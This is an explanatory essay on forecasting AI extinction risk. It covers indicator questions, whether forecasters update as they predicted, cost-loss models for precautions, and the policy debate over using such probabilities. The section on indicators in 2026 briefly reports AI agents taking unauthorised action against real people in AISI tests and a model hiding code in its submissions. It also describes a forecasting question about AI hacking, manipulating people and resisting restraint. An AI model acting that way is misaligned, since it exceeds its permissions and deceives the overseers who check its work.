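| The indicator happens | 60% | 20% | |
| Catastrophe, now | 25% | 1% | 24 points |
| Catastrophe, if the indicator happens | 35% | 3% | 32 points |
| Catastrophe, if it doesn't | 10% | 0.5% | 9.5 points |

The Institute assigns the indicator a compromise probability of 38%, based on the geometric mean of the two people's odds. The expected gap is then 0.38 × 32 + 0.62 × 9.5, or about 18 points, a quarter less than the current 24. The expected gap shrinks only because the two disagree about how likely the indicator is. If they gave it the same probability, each person's later estimates would average out to her present one, and the expected gap could not fall below 24 points. An indicator therefore helps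 to settle a dispute only if at least one side is likely to be surprised by it.

The two camps gave similar forecasts for some of the events that people usually argue about. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental tasks by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed about what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Few observations by 2030 could distinguish those two dates. AI's near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities also turned out to be weak indicators, although people often discuss them.

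Both groups expected to learn a lot from whether their peers changed their minds about AI risk. The Institute thinks the most likely reason is that a trusted colleague's change of mind would suggest surprising new information had come to light. That inference is reasonable if the colleague has seen something new. But if everyone waits for others to change their minds first, nobody will, and if one person does so for a bad reason, the others may follow. An assessor who uses this indicator should ask what evidence led the first people to change their minds.

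### Do forecasters move as they said they would?

Every value-of-information score depends on a forecaster's prediction of her own future opinion. McCaslin and colleagues propose testing these predictions after the 2030 questions have resolved. The Institute could ask the same forecasters for new estimates and compare them with the estimates their earlier answers implied.

The comparison works best in log-odds, ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)], because a move from 1% to 3% matters as much to a sceptic as a move from 25% to 50% to someone more worried. The sceptic in the first example said she would go from 1% to 3.37% if the indicator happened, a rise of 1.24 in log-odds. If she goes only to 1.5%, the rise is 0.41, a third of what she predicted. If forecasters generally move a third as far as they say, their scores greatly exaggerate how much they would learn from the questions.

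Conditional forecasts will probably not match what forecasters later think, because forecasters find them hard to make. McCaslin and colleagues report that their forecasters often began with incoherent answers, giving the catastrophe and the indicator together a higher probability than the catastrophe alone. The software asked forecasters to correct such answers, but the corrected numbers may still be a poor guide to what they will think in 2030.

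An indicator may also come true in a way that nobody had in mind. The question about AI shutting people out of their money resolves "yes" if AI systems keep 1% of a country's population from their financial assets for a year. For comparison, its terms include the nearly 800,000 accounts that British banks froze in 2019–20 over possible financial crime, or more than one for every hundred people. If banks automated this work and kept the accounts frozen for longer, the question could resolve "yes" because of fraud screening. A forecaster who had pictured AI taking over the state might then reasonably leave their long-range estimate unchanged.

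People also change their estimates for reasons other than an indicator resolving. Between July 2023 and the spring of 2024, two superforecasters in the study raised their estimates about fourfold, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that recent events or thinking through scenarios may have caused these changes. By comparison, three-quarters of the superforecasters' answers implied that an indicator would raise their estimates by a factor of 1.5 or less. One person's change after an indicator resolves would therefore be very weak evidence that the indicator caused it.

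We can estimate how many people the test needs. Suppose forecasters give an indicator a 30% chance and would multiply their estimates by 1.5 if it happened. If it doesn't happen, they should lower their estimates by about a fifth, or 0.24 in log-odds. If other influences typically move each person's estimate by a factor of two in either direction, the sample-size formula used earlier for comparing scores gives

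*N* ≈ (1.645 × 0.69/0.24)² ≈ 22

With about 22 forecasters, the average would move in the predicted direction 95% of the time. The eight superforecasters are too few, and even 22 would be too few if the same news moved everyone's estimates at once. The Institute could reduce that problem by comparing people who said an indicator mattered with people who said it didn't. It should be able to find both, since on every question at least one rater expected to learn little or nothing.

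An organiser could run the test before 2030 by asking a monthly panel such as LEAP how an event in the next six months would change its forecasts for 2030, then asking again soon after the event's deadline. The Institute has also tried conditional trees on baseball games, which produce results within hours. These games could show whether people can predict their own updates at all, but they would be weaker evidence about updates to extinction forecasts.

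Moving exactly as promised also doesn't make a forecaster accurate. Clara and David, whose estimates differed a hundredfold, could both pass.

### The indicators in 2026

The power-seeking question has a deadline of 2050, but it could resolve much sooner. It resolves yes only if developers try to disable or destroy an AI system that cost at least $5 million to develop, after the system shows one of several behaviours. These include hacking and manipulating people without being told to, taking control of a bank account, and resisting its developers' attempts to restrain it.

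AISI's tests in July 2026, in which agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, seem to meet the question's condition about behaviour. They don't clearly meet the rest, because AISI did not build the models and ending a test run is different from disabling the system. The question's terms also don't cover a developer that withdraws a model from customers after such an incident but keeps using it internally, so a judge would have to decide whether that counted.

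The question about deception could also resolve early, because it only requires a leading lab to report publicly that its own advanced system behaved deceptively. METR's discovery that GPT-5.6 Sol had hidden code in its submissions nearly meets this condition, but METR is an outside tester. The revenue question can't resolve "yes" before 2030. The combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew nearly fivefold in 2025, far faster than doubling every two years, but the question counts all revenue from deep learning, as estimated by certain market research firms.

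Other indicators will resolve only if someone arranges for them to be judged. The pathogen question resolves yes only if, on a panel of virologists and synthetic biologists, at least 60% think an extinction-level pathogen will be possible within 70 years and at least 30% think it could cost less than $5 million. The Institute could convene such a panel now and another in 2030, which would also show whether expert opinion had changed.

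The superforecasters have said that if the power-seeking question resolves "yes", they would multiply their extinction estimates by about 2.4 on average. The experts would multiply theirs by about 1.4. Applied to each group's average estimate, this would raise the superforecasters from 0.25% to 0.6% and the experts from about 17% to 24%. The difference between the groups would grow from 17 to 23 percentage points, but the ratio would fall from 67 to 39. Anyone who reports that the groups converged or diverged should therefore specify which measure they used.

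Forecasting sites could record such changes more continuously. On the power-seeking question, Metaculus showed 70% in October 2024, and Manifold's *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down due to exhibiting power-seeking behavior?* showed 66% in May 2025. Both are higher than the 2023 survey averages of 38% for superforecasters and 54% for experts. But the Metaculus figure came from only 12 people, and the sites and the survey each had different respondents, so the higher figures don't show that anyone's opinion changed.

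In another Manifold market, *Conditional on the following events*, traders estimate how the indicators would affect extinction risk. In May 2026 it gave a 45% chance of extinction if developers shut down an AI for seeking power and 13% if they didn't. It also gave 13% if deep learning revenue doubled every two years and 5% if it didn't. By the law of total probability, the first pair implies an overall chance of extinction of at least 13%, and the second implies at most 13%, so the four prices are coherent only if such a shutdown is impossible and the revenue growth is certain. The market seems to have had only two traders, and it would need many more before changes in its prices could show how people respond when an indicator resolves.

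## Judging whether a forecast helps a decision

A near-term question whose answer would change an extinction estimate is useful to a regulator only if the new estimate could change what she does. Meteorologists judge this with a simple model, which Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces to the early twentieth century. In this model, someone can pay a cost *C* for a precaution that fully prevents a loss *L*.

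| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the precaution | *C* | *C* |
| Doesn't take it | *L* | 0 |

If the event has probability *p*, going without the precaution costs *pL* on average. As Palmer and Richardson explain in *Decisions, decisions…!* (2014), the precaution is therefore worth taking when *pL* is greater than *C*, or

*p* > *C*/*L*

Suppose human extinction would be a loss of 1,000 units, and some precaution would remove all risk of extinction from AI until 2100. Without the precaution, the expected loss is 3.8 units if the XPT superforecasters' estimate of that risk (0.38%) is right, and 30 units if the AI experts' estimate (3%) is right. The last column below shows how much a regulator who finds both estimates equally plausible would gain, on average, from learning which is right.

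| Cost of the precaution | *C*/*L* | At 0.38% | At 3% | Gain from settling the dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% | take it | take it | 0 |
| 10 | 1% | don't | take it | 3.1 |
| 20 | 2% | don't | take it | 5.0 |
| 50 | 5% | don't | don't | 0 |

If the precaution cost 10 units, she would take it based on the average estimate of 1.69%. If she then learned that 0.38% was right, she would skip it, saving 10 units but accepting an expected loss of 3.8. She has a 50% chance of this net gain of 6.2, so learning which estimate is right is worth 3.1 units on average. If the precaution cost less than 3.8 or more than 30, the eightfold disagreement would not change her choice.

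The probability must cover the same period as the precaution. If the risk is the same every year from 2022 to 2100, the two estimates of 0.38% and 3% imply annual risks of about 0.005% and 0.039%. Someone deciding on a safeguard that lasts one year should compare *C*/*L* with these annual risks.

The model also requires us to put every consequence on one scale, which is hard for extinction. If we count only the 8 billion people alive today and value each life at $1 million, *L* is $8,000 trillion. By the superforecasters' estimate, a complete precaution would then be worth up to $30 trillion, about a quarter of the world's yearly output. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay for AI as Normal Technology, worry about this kind of calculation, because even a 1% risk to billions of lives seems to justify draconian measures such as stopping AI development. However, the $30 trillion figure applies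 only to a complete precaution, which nobody can buy.

### Precautions that work only in part

If a precaution removes only a share *r* of the risk, it is worth taking when

*p* > *C*/(*rL*)

A precaution that removes a tenth of the risk therefore needs a probability ten times higher to justify the same cost than one that removes all of it. Disagreement about *r* can matter more than disagreement about *p*. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk at 0.38% and thinks compulsory safety testing would remove a tenth of it, or 0.038 percentage points. Another puts the risk at 3% but thinks testing would remove only a hundredth of it, or 0.03 points. The first forecaster should be willing to pay more for testing, despite giving the lower estimate of the risk.

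A precaution can also backfire. Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions on AI development to increase existential risk. If they are right, *r* is negative and the restrictions aren't worth having whatever probability is forecast, even if they cost nothing.

Other precautions reduce the damage without changing the probability. Harvard Kennedy School (2026) reports that at a panel in June, Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official, described success in a disaster as 4,000 deaths instead of 100,000. If an AI failure had a 1% chance of causing such a disaster, preparations that achieved this reduction would save an average of 960 lives. This reasoning works for blackouts and epidemics, but not for extinction, because preparations can't make extinction less severe.

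### Waiting for evidence

A regulator can often wait, and waiting is most attractive when the precaution is irreversible. Suppose she finds estimates of 0.38% and 3% equally plausible and is considering a permanent ban that costs 10 units as soon as she imposes it. A study will show next year which estimate is right.

Banning now costs 10. If she waits and the study supports 0.38%, she never imposes the ban and accepts a risk worth 3.8. If it supports 3%, she imposes the ban and has also run one year's share of the larger risk. Let *w* be the share of the total risk that falls in that year. Waiting then costs

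0.5 × 3.8 + 0.5 × (10 + 30*w*) = 6.9 + 15*w*

The expected loss from waiting is less than 10, the loss from imposing the ban now, as long as *w*, the share of the risk that falls in the next year, is below about 21%. If the risk is spread evenly over 78 years, *w* is 1.3% and the expected loss from waiting is about 7.1. Someone who thinks a quarter of the risk falls in the next year should impose the ban now.

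The case for waiting also depends on how likely the evidence is to settle the question. If the study has only a 10% chance of giving a clear answer, and the regulator will impose the ban anyway when it doesn't, the expected loss from waiting is 9.9, so waiting is barely worthwhile. The two camps in the adversarial collaboration expected one of the best near-term indicators to narrow their disagreement by only about 5%, so a regulator who waits for evidence to resolve it may wait a long time.

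If she could lift the ban at any time and its cost accrued year by year, she should start the ban at once, because a year of it would cost 10/78, or 0.13 units, and avoid 0.22 units of risk. She could then lift it if the study supported 0.38%.

Sometimes the permissive choice is the irreversible one. A company that publishes a model's trained parameters can't take them back once people have downloaded them. In that case, the same calculation favours holding the model back until the study is finished.

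Some precautions also take years to prepare. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), suggests that governments can wait for signs of job losses before expanding help for workers, but must build retraining programmes and unemployment insurance beforehand. It also lists easily overlooked harms of acting too early, such as rules that small companies can't afford to follow and research that nobody pursues. Nobody can count the inventions that a premature rule prevented, so an estimate of *C* will probably be too low.

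### When the better-scoring forecast is worth less

Two users can rank the same forecasters in opposite orders, and a scoring rule can match only one of those rankings. Suppose a company releases 100 AI products a year. Ninety have a 1% chance of a serious failure and ten have a 10% chance. Each failure causes a loss of 100 units, and extra testing would prevent it. Two forecasters, Farah and Greg, can both tell the risky releases from the ordinary ones, but Farah's probabilities are too low and Greg's are too high.

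| | Farah | Greg |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for an ordinary release (true risk 1%) | 0.5% | 4% |
| Forecast for a risky release (true risk 10%) | 4% | 20% |
| Expected Brier score (lower is better) | 0.0183 | 0.0197 |
| Company's yearly cost if testing costs 5 per release | 190 | 140 |
| Company's yearly cost if testing costs 15 per release | 190 | 240 |

Farah has the better Brier score. But if testing costs 5 units, it is worthwhile whenever the risk is above 5%, and a company that relies on Farah's forecasts will never test anything. Greg's exaggerated forecasts would lead it to test exactly the ten releases that need it. If testing costs 15 units, no release is worth testing, and the company would waste 50 units a year by following Greg's forecasts.

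Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, found the same reversal in a calculation about a disease that affects 20% of patients. A model that underestimated the risk had a Brier score of 0.154, and one that overestimated it had 0.171. They then measured net benefit, which for a treatment threshold *t* is

share of patients rightly treated − share needlessly treated × *t*/(1 − *t*)

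At a threshold of 5%, suitable for a dangerous disease with a mild treatment, the overestimating model had a net benefit of 0.158 and the underestimating one 0.148. The difference equals treating 100 more sick people in every 10,000 patients with no increase in unnecessary treatments. Treating everybody would also have scored 0.158, so the overestimating model was barely better than using no model, and the underestimating one was worse.

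Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, explain why the Brier score can mislead a particular user. They define regret as the extra cost of relying on a forecast instead of knowing the outcome. The Brier score is proportional to a user's regret averaged evenly over every *C*/*L* from 0 to 1, so half of the weight goes to people whose precaution costs more than half the loss. Only 2.6% goes to those with ratios between 0.38% and 3%. The log score divides the weight at each ratio *c* by *c*(1 − *c*), which gives more weight to precautions that cost little relative to the loss.

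Flores and colleagues address this problem by averaging regret only over the ratios that users might plausibly have. If all the companies that use Farah's and Greg's forecasts have a *C*/*L* between 5% and 10%, they will all make the right decision using Greg's forecasts but skip tests they need using Farah's. Someone assessing AI forecasts could publish this score next to the ordinary one, choosing the range of ratios before anyone sees the forecasts.

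Low ratios seem to be common where people have measured them. Richardson cites 0.03 for raisin drying, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading extra fuel on aircraft, and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. He also shows that a forecast with little overall skill can help some users. Forecasts of heavy rain five days ahead had a Brier skill score of only 0.06, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than knowing how often heavy rain falls. Yet the users who gained most got about 60% of the benefit of perfect forecasts.

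Users can also correct a biased forecast if they know the bias. In *Budget Cutting and the Value of Weather Services*, Doswell and Brooks imagine a weather service that is always wrong. An intelligent user would find it quite valuable because she could prepare for the opposite of each forecast, but she would need a record of past forecasts and outcomes to learn that it is always wrong. Greg's company can learn from a few years of failures to treat his 20% as 10%, but no such record exists for the XPT's 3%.

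### Should governments use extinction probabilities?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable for public policy. They do not object to such forecasts as an academic exercise, and they accept that companies and other private decision makers may find them helpful.

They say a forecaster can persuade a sceptic in only three ways. One is to count similar past events, as insurers do with car accidents. They think the comparisons proposed for extinction from AI, such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

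Forecasters can also deduce a probability from a tested theory. For asteroids, astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and scientists can use data from nuclear tests to help estimate how large an impact must be to darken the sky and ruin farming. AI risk depends on technology and government, for which nobody has an equally reliable model.

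That leaves forecasters' own judgement, but their estimates vary too widely to guide anyone. A quarter of the XPT's AI experts gave 12% or more, while a quarter of its superforecasters gave a number too small to distinguish from zero on the published chart. Narayanan and Kapoor put the difference at a factor of at least 100. They argue that a good record on other questions doesn't help much, because exaggerating rare risks hardly worsens a forecaster's score.

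Their last argument is about legitimacy. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons, and shouldn't rely on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If it stops companies from publishing their models' parameters, it must explain to the people who lose out why the risk justifies the sacrifice, and citing a forecaster's estimate of 3% doesn't explain that.

Molly Hickman, who worked at Metaculus and previously at the Forecasting Research Institute, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that policymakers can't avoid estimates. She says we all have implicit models of what is worth worrying about and what requires intervention. Narayanan and Kapoor have one too, since they say that restrictions would increase existential risk, and she asks by how much.

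The cost-loss model makes this reply more exact. A government that refuses a precaution with a *C*/*L* of 1% is acting as if *p* × *r* were below 1%. It might believe that the danger is small or that the precaution wouldn't work, and its refusal doesn't show which. It might also refuse because it thinks it has no right to impose the cost, in which case its decision doesn't imply any probability.

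Hickman also argues that giving forecasts as numbers reveals disagreements that words hide. She imagines two people, one who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and another who puts it at 10%. The first gives a 1% chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, so the attack would surprise them, and they would raise their estimate of catastrophe to one in a thousand. The second gives the attack an 80% chance, so it would not surprise them, and they would raise their estimate only to 10.2%.

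The first person's numbers in her example are also inconsistent, which she doesn't mention. They imply a 1% × 0.1% chance of both the attack and the catastrophe, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the first person's estimate for the catastrophe alone. To be consistent with that estimate, the chance of catastrophe after an attack could be no higher than one in 10,000. Nobody could have found this mistake if the first person had called the risk "negligible" and said that an attack would make her "more concerned".

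Hickman's evidence that such numbers can help comes from the war in Ukraine. In December 2021, Metaculus forecasters gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade before 2023. They gave 45% on 28 January, when President Biden was calling an invasion a distinct possibility, and 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article saying that Russia would not invade. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is a good example of a crowd making sense of conflicting reports, but Narayanan and Kapoor already accept forecasts like this one, which concerned a familiar kind of event and could be checked within weeks.

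Other critics point out that the unreliability of forecasts is no reason to prefer low estimates. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked how they could be confident that restrictions are unnecessary if nobody can estimate the risk. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues for urgent investigation and investment in precautions even if there is only a 1% chance that, within a decade, people will develop a technology that humanity might not survive. This argument supports research better than it supports any particular restriction, because research is cheap and useful whether the risk is 0.38% or 3%.

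Narayanan and Kapoor reply in a footnote that the burden of proof is unequal. People cite high estimates to justify limits on freedom, so those estimates need defending, including against claims that they are too high. Low estimates would need the same scrutiny if someone used them to justify restrictive policies.

The two sides therefore agree on some points. Hickman says the exact distribution of extinction estimates matters less to policymakers than the precursors to catastrophe, and Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to respond faster to evidence. They disagree about what a government should do when it has only a weakly supported estimate. Hickman thinks such an estimate is still information and can help decide how to divide resources between AI, asteroids and climate change. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it can't justify a burdensome rule, and that people should remain free unless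 a restriction is justified.

Narayanan and Kapoor treat justification as a condition that a rule must meet, so a large enough *L* can't make up for its absence. Raising *C* for every restriction that a government can't explain wouldn't capture this. If that tripled *C*, a rule that was worthwhile above a probability of 1% would need 3%, but a large enough *L* could still make it worthwhile. Better forecasts can't settle this disagreement, which applies mostly to rules that restrict people and much less to a government's choice of what to research or monitor.

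### Policies for a wide range of estimates

A government that distrusts any single estimate can ask for a range. Narayanan and Kapoor cite work by Friedman and Zeckhauser showing that two forecasts with the same probability can have very different implications for policymakers. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction forecasts lack a sound basis in evidence and a narrow range of reasonable opinion, two of the things that should give a policymaker confidence.

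A forecast that gives only a single probability doesn't show how much further study would be worth. Suppose two risks each have a 1% probability of causing a loss of 1,000 units, and preventing either one costs 20 units. The expected loss from each is 10 units, so prevention isn't worthwhile on present estimates. The estimate for the first risk is firm, but for the second there is a 10% chance that the true probability is 9.1% and a 90% chance that it is 0.1%. A study that revealed the true probability would be worth nothing for the first risk. For the second, it would have a 10% chance of prompting a precaution that saves 91 − 20 = 71 units on average, so the study would be worth 7.1 units.

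Forecasters should state the range in numbers too. At the panel that Harvard Kennedy School reported on, Tetlock said that phrases such as "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from 20% to 80%. He added that prominent forecasters have little incentive to be more exact, because they risk losing status if they are wrong.

A government can also choose policies that do well across the range, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. In this invented example, extinction again costs 1,000 units. Testing and monitoring cost 0.5 units and remove 20% of the risk, while strict limits on development cost 12 and remove 60%. The table shows the total expected cost of each policy.

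| Policy | Risk 0.38% | Risk 3% | Risk 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 3.8 | 30.0 | 120.0 |
| Testing and monitoring | 3.5 | 24.5 | 96.5 |
| Strict limits | 13.5 | 24.0 | 60.0 |

Testing and monitoring are best if the risk is 0.38% and almost best if it is 3%, but at 12%, which a quarter of the AI experts matched or exceeded, they do 36.5 units worse than strict limits. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but their reader asked whether we should also check that the policies help if the risk is high. The table supports checking both, because whether a policy is robust depends on which estimates we test it against. At zero risk, monitoring would lose 0.5 units and gain nothing unless it had other benefits, such as catching ordinary software faults.

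Sarma and colleagues recommend a similar strategy for dealing with uncertainty about when AGI will arrive. They favour expertise, the ability to test AI systems, and forums for international coordination, which would be useful whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050. They contrast these with policies that make sense only under one timeline, such as strict safety requirements in the near future.

### Scenarios and triggers

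Sarma and colleagues propose that governments treat AGI forecasts as scenarios to prepare for. They note that defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. This approach avoids arguments about whether a risk is 1% or 3%, but planners still have to judge which scenarios are more likely, because they can't prepare for everything. They leave out an alien invasion, for example, because they think it far less likely than a war.

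Each scenario should come with observable events that would make the government reconsider. Sarma and colleagues suggest two: AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. They would also match the kind of evidence to the policy, with the government adjusting security measures to what AI systems demonstrably can do, and help for workers to changes in the economy.

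They warn against "trip wires", thresholds that would automatically trigger a response. AI systems have already passed professional exams and mastered tests meant to stay difficult for years, without dramatic changes in policy. People struggle to set a threshold in advance and dispute its meaning once a system crosses it.

Some automatic responses still seem justified under the cost-loss model. Suppose 10% of new models have a dangerous capability, and a test detects 80% of those but gives a false alarm for 10% of the others. After a positive result, the chance that the capability is real is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.09), or 47%. That is more than enough to justify a two-week delay costing 1% of the possible damage, so a government could make such a delay automatic. A positive result alone would not justify a response costing 60% of the damage, so officials should look at the case first.

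If a trigger only prompts reconsideration, officials can reconsider and do nothing. It would help to specify beforehand who must decide and by what date, and to require them to publish their reasons. Sarma and colleagues also concede that watching and adjusting may be too slow if AGI arrives in the late 2020s.

### Forecasts conditional on a policy

Sarma and colleagues say decision makers have underused forecasts partly because they can learn little from a 20% chance of some event about whether they could change it. They recommend forecasting what would happen under different policies. These forecasts would supply both *p* and *r*, the two numbers used in the cost-loss model.

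Forecasts conditional on whether a law passes are easy to misread, because governments tend to pass laws when they are already worried. Suppose AI looks alarming in 20% of possible futures and calm in the rest. Without a licensing law, the chance of a catastrophe is 10% in the alarming futures and 1% in the calm ones. The law would cut both by 30%, to 7% and 0.7%. Parliament passes it in 80% of the alarming futures and 10% of the calm ones. Catastrophe then follows in 4.9% of the futures with the law and 1.5% of those without it. Perfectly accurate conditional forecasts would therefore make the law look as if it tripled the risk, even though it lowers the risk in both kinds of future.

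The question writer can avoid this by asking what would happen if a coin toss decided whether the law passed. That removes the link between the law and the level of alarm, but forecasters must still imagine a world without the law. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay doubted that they can. We can picture companies that ignore their carbon emissions, but AI companies make their systems more reliable and controllable as part of making a good product, so it is unclear what "no safety measures" would mean. The question should therefore name the measures in force in each case, such as this year's rules with and without compulsory testing.

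Nobody can check a forecast for a policy that the government rejects, but trials of smaller policies offer a partial check. A regulator could randomly choose which AI products to inspect, ask forecasters beforehand how much inspections will reduce failures, and compare the failure rates of inspected and uninspected products a year later. If inspections cut the failure rate from 20% to 10%, the regulator would need about 200 products in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. A forecaster who did well on several such trials would have shown some skill at judging *r*, though only for common failures.

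### Whether anyone uses the forecasts

An official may quote a probability without using it to make a decision. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say that figure is about a thousand times higher than they would associate with techno-optimism. If people can read 15% as reassuring, we can learn little about what they will do from the fact that it was published.

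AI companies' rules for acting on evidence mostly depend on tests. Sarma and colleagues describe safety frameworks at leading laboratories that require stronger protections once a model shows a specific dangerous capability. A company can follow such a rule without estimating the probability of a catastrophe, although whoever set the threshold must have had some view of how dangerous a model past it would be.

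Outside AI, organisations have been slow to adopt forecasting methods, even where these worked. Paal notes in *An assessment of methods to improve individual and institutional decision-making* that the US intelligence community funded the tournament that identified the first superforecasters but did not adopt its methods. Microsoft, Google and Goldman Sachs tried internal prediction markets, but most organisations that tried them stopped. The effort required doesn't fully explain this, since Norway's defence research establishment ran a three-year tournament on 240 questions with less than half of one researcher's annual work.

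Relevance may be the larger obstacle, because many important decisions depend on broad judgements that no precise question captures. At the Harvard panel, Karger said researchers often start with the academic literature but should start with questions policymakers care about.

One way to judge whether a forecast would help a decision is to ask officials, before they see any forecast, what they would do if the probability were 0.1%, 1% or 10%. If they would do the same in all three cases, they don't need the forecast for that decision. If their answer changes between 1% and 10%, forecasters know to focus on that range. Writing the answers down also makes it possible to check later whether the forecast influenced the officials.
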